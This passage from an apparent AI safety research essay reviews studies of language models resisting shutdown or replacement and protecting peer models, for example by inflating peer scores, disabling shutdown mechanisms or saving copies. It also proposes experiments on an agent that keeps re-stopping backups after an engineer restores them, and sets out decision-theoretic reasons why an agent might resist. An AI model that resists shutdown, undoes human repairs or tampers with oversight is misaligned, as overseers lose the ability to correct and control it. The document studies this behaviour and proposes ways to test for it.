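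Other evidence is more consistent with self-preservation. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and Moresca (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 23 models to judge whether a newer system should replace an older one. Each model judged the same case twice, once as the system facing replacement and once as its proposed successor. For most models, the verdict depended on the assigned role rather than the merits of the case more than 40% of the time. They invented drawbacks to switching when they were the older system and dismissed them when they were the newer one. Judging a hypothetical dispute is very different from disabling a real shutdown mechanism, but an unfinished task cannot explain this bias.

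Models may also resist the shutdown of other models, as in University of California research described by Fortune (2026). The researchers suggest that the models may have copied protective behaviour from human writing, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. An agent that protects itself could be acting on the same aversion.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025. It rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", meaning some evidence supports it but the studies have serious limitations. None of the 19 studies gave strong grounds to expect the same behaviour outside the laboratory.

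### Shutdown requests to models of 2026

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent rates, from 63,000 tests on seven models. The researchers cut off recordings of agents at work partway through, inserted a shutdown request and noted how a model responded. The recordings came from two sets of test tasks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from the real programming sessions in SWE-chat.

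A model could respond to a shutdown request by stopping, postponing, refusing or first checking a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its operator. Averaged across models, non-compliance was highest on Terminal-Bench 2, at 3.6% of tests, followed by SWE-chat at 1.4% and SWE-bench Verified at 0.8%. Rates differed widely between models, as the Terminal-Bench 2 results show. The last column covers tests in which the researchers hid a fake request in a file or query result, and the model should have ignored that request.

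| Model | Did not comply, signature available | Did not comply, no signature | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

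These figures suggest a fourth explanation, doubt about who sent the request. When requests were unsigned, Fable 5 ignored almost a quarter of the genuine ones, but it also ignored all but one of the fakes. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed nearly all the genuine requests and most of the fakes. Gemini would look much safer on genuine requests alone, but it may have obeyed some of them only because it stops for anyone who asks.

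The signature may not be the only reason for the lower rates. The version with signatures also included advance notice that a shutdown request might arrive and instructions for responding to it, much like Rajamanoharan and Nanda's clearer prompt.

Some models confirmed that a request was genuine and still did not stop. On SWE-chat, 60.8% of the non-compliant responses came after a successful check, or slightly under 1% of all SWE-chat tests. In one SWE-bench test, Kimi K3 verified a scheduled shutdown, then postponed the shutdown because it had finished a fix but not submitted it.

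Unfinished work was a common reason for non-compliance. In each dataset, between about a quarter and a third of the non-compliant responses said that the task came first or was nearly done. Another model labeled the reasons without a category for a wish to keep running, so the figures can't show how often that reason came up. Some non-compliance was harmless. In 18.5% of the cases on SWE-chat, the model chose "postpone" but agreed to stop and mentioned no remaining work.

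In all three datasets, non-compliance was lowest when the model was told that the requesting team had cancelled its task. This is consistent with models resisting being stopped in order to finish their task, since a cancelled task no longer needs finishing. A warning that the model had used 95% of its token budget could have the opposite effect. Kimi K3 treated one such warning as a reason to apply its fix quickly, even though the message told it to stop. The messages also differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

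Biyani and colleagues tested whether a model complies with a request, not whether it would disable a shutdown mechanism or stop someone from sending the request. An agent that persuaded its operator never to ask would score as fully compliant. These rates therefore don't show that models have improved since Palisade's experiments.

Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* repeats an earlier kind of test with a language model controlling a robot dog on patrol. The model sometimes prevented the shutdown after seeing, through the robot's camera, a person press a red button. It did so in 52 of 100 simulated trials and three of ten physical ones. With only ten physical trials, the true rate on the robot could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 60%. Instructions to allow the shutdown reduced the resistance in simulation but did not end it.

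### Lessons for a restoration test

Grok 4 resisted shutdown between 2% and 97% of the time, depending on the wording and position of one instruction. The result of a restoration test that used a single message from the engineer could therefore depend as much on that message as on the agent. Experimenters should try several wordings and positions and report the full range of results.

At least one version of the message should make clear what takes priority and how the agent can comply. It could say that the backups must stay on even if the agent can't finish the migration, and that the agent should use smaller batches or stop and report if it runs out of space. "I restarted the backups because we need a copy every night" is less clear because it gives a reason but doesn't cover what happens if the migration runs late. The agent should also have a way to check that the message came from the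 engineer. Experimenters could add a few fake messages to test whether the agent obeys anyone who writes to it.

A clear order can't replace the silent reversal, because an agent might obey the order whatever its reason for stopping the backups.

Experimenters could also adapt the DeepMind control, in which the shutdown came after the model submitted its answers. They could wait until the agent has copied and checked the last table, give it a small unrelated job such as writing a summary, and then restart the backups. As section 2 explained, an agent that stopped the backups only to complete the migration would by then have no reason to stop them again.

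### When the agent and its task stop together

A shutdown in the middle of a task threatens both the agent and its work, so resisting protects both. The engineer's restart of the backups doesn't threaten either in the same way, because the agent keeps running and can finish the migration with smaller batches. Agents that often resist shutdown therefore may not often restore a harmful outcome after humans reverse it. An agent could also stop at once whenever a person asked, but switch the backups off again each time it resumed work.

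The models in Palisade's maths task were also protecting something the user had asked for, whereas nobody asked the migration agent to stop the backups. A drive to finish the task could explain why the agent stops the backups again in order to complete the migration, but not why it would treat keeping them off as a goal in itself.

Shutdown experiments also differ in that the agent is told what is about to happen, so it can act beforehand. After a silent reversal, the agent first has to notice that something has changed, and section 4 describes how often agents fail to. An agent that reliably resists announced shutdowns might therefore leave most silent reversals in place because it never notices them.

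The last response on section 3's list, in which the agent removes the engineer's access to block the next reversal, is the closest to shutdown resistance. It attacks a person's means of control, as disabling a shutdown mechanism does. But the agent could be trying to keep the backups off or to keep itself free from interference, and its action would look the same either way. An experiment has to threaten the outcome and the agent separately to tell these motives apart.

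## How can defending an outcome be told apart from defending the agent?

Outcome defence means acting to keep or restore a state of the world against human correction, while self-defence means acting to keep the agent running, unmodified or in control. Each should appear when a person threatens the thing being defended.

### Threatening the backups and the agent separately

Experimenters can vary the two threats independently. In half of the runs, the engineer restarts the backups, and in the other half she leaves them off. Within each half, every second agent also receives a notice that its own machine will shut down in an hour. A pure outcome defender wants only to keep the backups off, and a pure self-defender wants only to keep running:

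| | No shutdown notice | Shutdown notice |
|---|---|---|
| Backups stay off | Outcome defender: does nothing. Self-defender: does nothing. | Outcome defender: accepts the shutdown if it expects the backups to stay off. Self-defender: resists. |
| Engineer restarts the backups | Outcome defender: stops them again. Self-defender: leaves them on. | Outcome defender: stops them again, and resists if it expects someone to restart them once it is gone. Self-defender: resists, but leaves the backups on. |

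The agent is probably protecting the stoppage if it removes the engineer's access after a restart but not after a shutdown notice, and probably protecting itself if the pattern is reversed. The runs with neither threat show how often it would have removed her access anyway.

The runs with both threats show whether one threat changes how the agent responds to the other. Suppose agents resist the shutdown in 10 of 100 runs when the backups stay off and in 45 of 100 when the engineer has restarted them. The difference is 35 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 24 to 46. An agent defending only itself would have no reason to respond to the restart, so much of this resistance is probably meant to keep the backups off. The restart might also have made the agent more wary of the engineer, which the counts alone would not show.

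The shutdown notice should give a reason unrelated to the backups, such as saving money on the machine. A notice that said "We are shutting you down because you stopped the backups" would threaten both the agent and the outcome. The notice should also come after the agent has finished the migration, as in the control adapted from DeepMind in section 8, because an earlier shutdown would threaten that task too.

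### Why wanting an outcome is a reason to keep running

An agent may rarely defend only an outcome or only itself, because an agent that wants an outcome can often do more for it by staying on. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves unless something counteracts the tendency. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he gave the example of a robot rewarded only for winning games of chess. Its goal doesn't include survival, but it can't win games while unplugged, so it has a reason to prevent anyone from unplugging it.

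*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) distinguishes valuing survival for its own sake from valuing it as a means. Under a fairly wide range of conditions, agents designed to place no value on their own survival would still have a reason to survive in order to achieve what they do value.

A short calculation shows when that reason is strong enough. Let V be the value of the outcome to the agent, p the chance that the outcome holds if the agent keeps running, and q the chance that it holds without the agent. Let c be the cost of resisting, such as the effort involved or the harm to other things the agent values. If resistance is certain to work, the agent expects pV − c from resisting and qV from accepting the shutdown. It therefore does better by resisting when

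(p − q)V > c.

Take V = 10, p = 0.9 and c = 3. If the engineer will probably restart the backups once the agent is gone, q might be 0.2. Resisting then gains 0.7 × 10 = 7, which is more than c, so the agent resists. If the backups will probably stay off anyway, q might be 0.8. Resisting then gains only 1, which is less than c, so the agent accepts the shutdown even though it values having the backups off just as much.

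An agent may also accept a shutdown because it expects resistance to fail. If resistance works only 40% of the time, the gain at q = 0.2 falls from 7 to 2.8, just below the cost. Whether the agent complies would then depend on how well the company had secured the shutdown mechanism.

Retraining can give an outcome defender a stronger reason to resist than shutdown does. If the company retrains the agent to keep backups on, the agent will itself work against the old outcome, and q might fall to 0.05. The gain from resisting is then 8.5. Bostrom similarly argues that keeping their final goals is in a sense more fundamental than survival for such agents. Gallow tests this kind of claim with decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence* and finds that rationality favours choices that preserve an agent's desires, even when those desires are random.

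### The successor test

Experimenters can raise q without changing the agent's other goals. They tell the agent that another system will take over the server after the shutdown and keep the backups off, then see whether the agent resists less. In the comparison runs, they say that the other system will turn the backups on. The agent is told about a successor in both cases, so a difference in resistance should come from what it is told about the backups.

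To see what the test can distinguish, let B be the value that the agent places on its own continued running. It resists when (p − q)V + B is greater than c. With p = 0.9 and c = 3:

| Agent | V | B | Gain at q = 0.2 | Gain at q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome defender | 10 | 0 | 7: resists | 1: accepts |
| Self-defender | 0 | 5 | 5: resists | 5: resists |
| Mostly outcome, slightly self | 10 | 1 | 8: resists | 2: accepts |

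The test separates the outcome defender from the self-defender, but not from the mixed agent, which also has a slight wish to keep running. Lowering the penalty for resisting to 1.5 would reveal that wish, because at q = 0.8 the mixed agent would then resist the shutdown while the outcome defender would still accept it.

An agent that defends an outcome may even favor its own shutdown. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives an extreme case in which two AIs have the same goals and the weaker may destroy itself so that the stronger can take charge. In the inequality, q is then greater than p, which means that the outcome is less likely if the weaker AI stays on.

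Continued resistance is harder to interpret because the agent may not believe the experimenters' message. Omohundro expects agents with copies or proxies to keep protecting themselves, since each is more certain of its own commitment to its goal than of anyone else's. If the message implies a q of 0.8 but the agent estimates 0.5, the gain is 4 and an agent defending the outcome still resists. Letting the agent check the successor's settings, or watch it work for a day, would help the agent judge whether the message is true.

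The successor should also be a different model from the agent. Bostrom points out that software agents can make exact duplicates of themselves, so preserving one particular copy may not matter to them. An agent that was defending itself, but regarded a copy as itself, would stop resisting, and the experimenters would wrongly conclude that it had been defending the outcome.

Another problem is that a successor configured to keep the backups off suggests that the company wants them off. Experimenters can avoid this by lowering p instead, for example with a technician's lock that keeps the backups on whether or not the agent is running. Then p and q are both close to zero, and an outcome defender that knows about the lock has nothing to gain by staying on. If its resistance drops with both the lock and the successor, the company's apparent approval is unlikely to be the reason.

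### Accepting shutdown while restoring the harm

An agent can accept every shutdown and still undo every repair. The clearest demonstration comes from Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, which introduced that term into AI safety. They call an agent corrigible if it does at least four things:

- It tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers.
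- It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the breakage.
- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, including in any new systems it builds.

These conditions mainly concern correcting the agent, not repairing what it has done to the world. An agent that openly stops the backups again might satisfy all four, unless the backups count as a safety measure. Soares and colleagues present the four as a minimum ("at least"), so a wider definition could also require the agent to accept repairs.

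They then try to design a goal that makes an agent indifferent to its shutdown button. In their model, the agent acts, the programmers press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. Suppose the agent gets 10 points if nobody presses the button and 4 if it shuts down after a press. With a 50% chance of a press, its expected score is 7. Suppose a trick cuts that chance to 10% but loses the agent 1 point if nobody presses the button. The expected score rises to 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4 = 8.5, so the agent uses the trick. If shutting down also earned 10 points, the expected score would be 10 without the trick and 9.1 with it, so the agent wouldn't use it.

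Too high a reward for shutting down creates the opposite problem. If the reward were 20, the agent would gain by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by doing harm on purpose. An agent that keeps stopping the backups could in principle be trying to provoke its own shutdown. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) argues that this danger is less serious than it looks and that agents which want to shut down are a promising approach to safety.

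The indifference method adjusts the agent's utility so that the agent expects exactly as much utility if somebody presses the shutdown button as if nobody does. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent then shuts down when somebody presses the button and won't give up any utility to change the chance of a press. They also prove that, before any press, the agent acts exactly as if nobody will press the button.

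This last result matters for restoration. Suppose the agent's ordinary goal includes keeping the backups off. If the engineer restarts them five mornings in a row, the agent stops them each time, but when she presses the shutdown button on the sixth morning, the agent shuts down at once. In the two-by-two design, this agent would accept every shutdown and undo every repair it had time to undo.

The harm might continue even after the shutdown. Soares and colleagues show that an indifferent agent won't accept the slightest inconvenience to make the systems it builds obey the shutdown command. An agent that had written a separate program to stop the backups every night would have no reason to make that program stop too. Experimenters should therefore keep watching the server until at least one more backup is due after the shutdown.

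### Treating a correction as information

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that is meant to do whatever is best for a human but is uncertain what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off.

Suppose stopping the backups is worth 10 to the company if the company would want it, and −10 if not. The agent thinks there is a 60% chance that the company would want it. Acting at once is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the engineer always decides correctly, waiting for her decision is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because she blocks the action whenever it would do harm. The agent therefore has a reason to leave its off switch working.

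Even if she decides wrongly 10% of the time, waiting is still worth 5. But if the agent is certain it is right, acting is worth 10 and waiting only 9, so it does better by bypassing her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that an agent that is certain it knows the human's preferences should wait only if the human is perfectly rational. They don't think an agent should always defer, and give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool.

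Unlike indifference to a button, this reasoning extends naturally to repairs. Suppose the engineer would restart the backups 90% of the time if stopping them was a mistake and 10% of the time if it wasn't. After a restart, the chance that the agent was right falls from 60% to

0.6 × 0.1 / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9) ≈ 14%.

Stopping the backups again would now be worth about −7, so the agent leaves them on. This works only if the agent knows that a person restarted them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast a human pressing the switch with a random event such as lightning, which reveals nothing about what the human wants. Likewise, an agent that mistakes the restart for a fault learns nothing from it about what the person wants.

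An agent like this would accept both repairs and shutdowns for the same reason, so its developers would not need to train each response separately. The proof doesn't show whether language models reason this way, which is an empirical question.

### When a model protects another model

In some experiments, models defend another model rather than themselves or the state of a server. Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, gave eight models office tasks in which following instructions would lead to the shutdown of another model, the peer. Nobody asked them to protect the peer, and all they knew about it was how earlier work with it had gone. All eight protected it at least sometimes, for instance by giving it higher marks than it deserved, disabling its shutdown or saving a copy of it. The rates reached 99% for peers that had been cooperative.

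Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly objected openly, refusing tasks that would lead to a peer model's shutdown and arguing that the peer deserved an appeal.

Under the definitions above, protecting a peer is a form of outcome defence, because the peer's survival is a state of the world outside the agent. But it deserves separate treatment because, like self-defence, it stops people from switching off an AI system.

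A peer can also change how a model responds to its own shutdown. Kahn reports that Gemini 3 Pro tampered with its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of cases on average when it knew of a peer, and in 1% when it did not. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang found larger increases, from 1% to 43% for GPT-4o and from 2% to 83% for Gemini 3 Flash. However, models varied widely, and at least one of the four Yang tested complied fully.

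These increases look like self-defence, but the model may partly be trying to protect its peer. Kahn describes Gemini 3 Flash reasoning that its peer would "lose its partner" if Gemini were gone. A version of the successor test could check this by telling the model that another system will look after the peer. If the model then accepts its own shutdown, it was probably resisting for the peer's sake. The increases might instead occur because mentioning a peer draws the model's attention to shutdown in general, in which case the reassurance should make little difference.

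An independent replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, tested five of the models with 50 runs per condition. It reproduced the finding that models protect peers more after good cooperation, but not the size of the effect. Rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from those in the original study by more than 20 percentage points, possibly because the model behind the service had changed.

The same project replaced the peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. The four models tested protected the human about as much as the AI, with no significant difference. A general reluctance to harm a colleague explains this better than a special loyalty among AI systems does, although neither team has established the cause.

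### Whether there is a goal to defend

All of this may seem to assume that language models have more stable goals than they do. Much evidence suggests that their behaviour depends heavily on the prompt. Elstner reports that the rate of scheming (covertly pursuing a goal against the wishes of the people in charge) was close to zero in four realistic settings, with a maximum of 3% for one model. However, the rate could be high when prompts were written to encourage goal-directed behaviour. *SchemeArena* (2026) likewise found that giving agents a long-term goal increased scheming more than any other factor it varied.

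Prompts don't even have consistent effects. *Testing Scheming Drivers on Instrumental Convergence Evals* found that the same phrases encouraging long-term thinking and agency had opposite effects on Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview depending on the rest of the prompt. Grok 4's resistance to shutdown ranged from 2% to 97% depending on the wording and position of one instruction, as the previous section described. If a model defends whatever its prompt emphasises, it may not be acting on any goal of its own.

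The peer experiments fit this account less well. Dawn Song, who led them, told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no language stressing the task's importance. The models could still have been playing a role suggested by the scenario, one of the explanations her team considers.

The two-by-two design classifies agents by which threats change their behaviour, so it doesn't require settling whether an agent has a goal in any deeper sense. The thermostat from section 2 counts as a pure outcome defender either way, because it does nothing to stop someone from unplugging it. An engineer who knows that an agent behaves like this can rely on the off switch, but she can't rely on her repairs lasting while the agent is running.

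A behavioural label applies only to the model with the instructions and tools it had in the test. Experimenters should repeat the test with several prompts. If the label changes between prompts, they should report it as a property of the setup, not of the model.

Using the inequality requires assuming that V is fixed, which the label does not require. Experimenters can check this assumption by raising q in steps, from a successor certain to turn the backups on to one certain to keep them off. If the agent is defending the outcome, its resistance should fall as q rises. If resistance varies with no pattern, or changes more when the experimenters reword the message than when they change q, the inequality can't be used to predict that agent's behavior, but the counts from the four conditions would still be valid.

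Song argues that peer-preservation has the same practical implications whatever its cause. That is reasonable for monitoring, since a disabled shutdown mechanism is dangerous in any case. It is less convincing for repair. If the model was following cues in its prompt, a new prompt may be enough, but a preference acquired in training could persist under any prompt.
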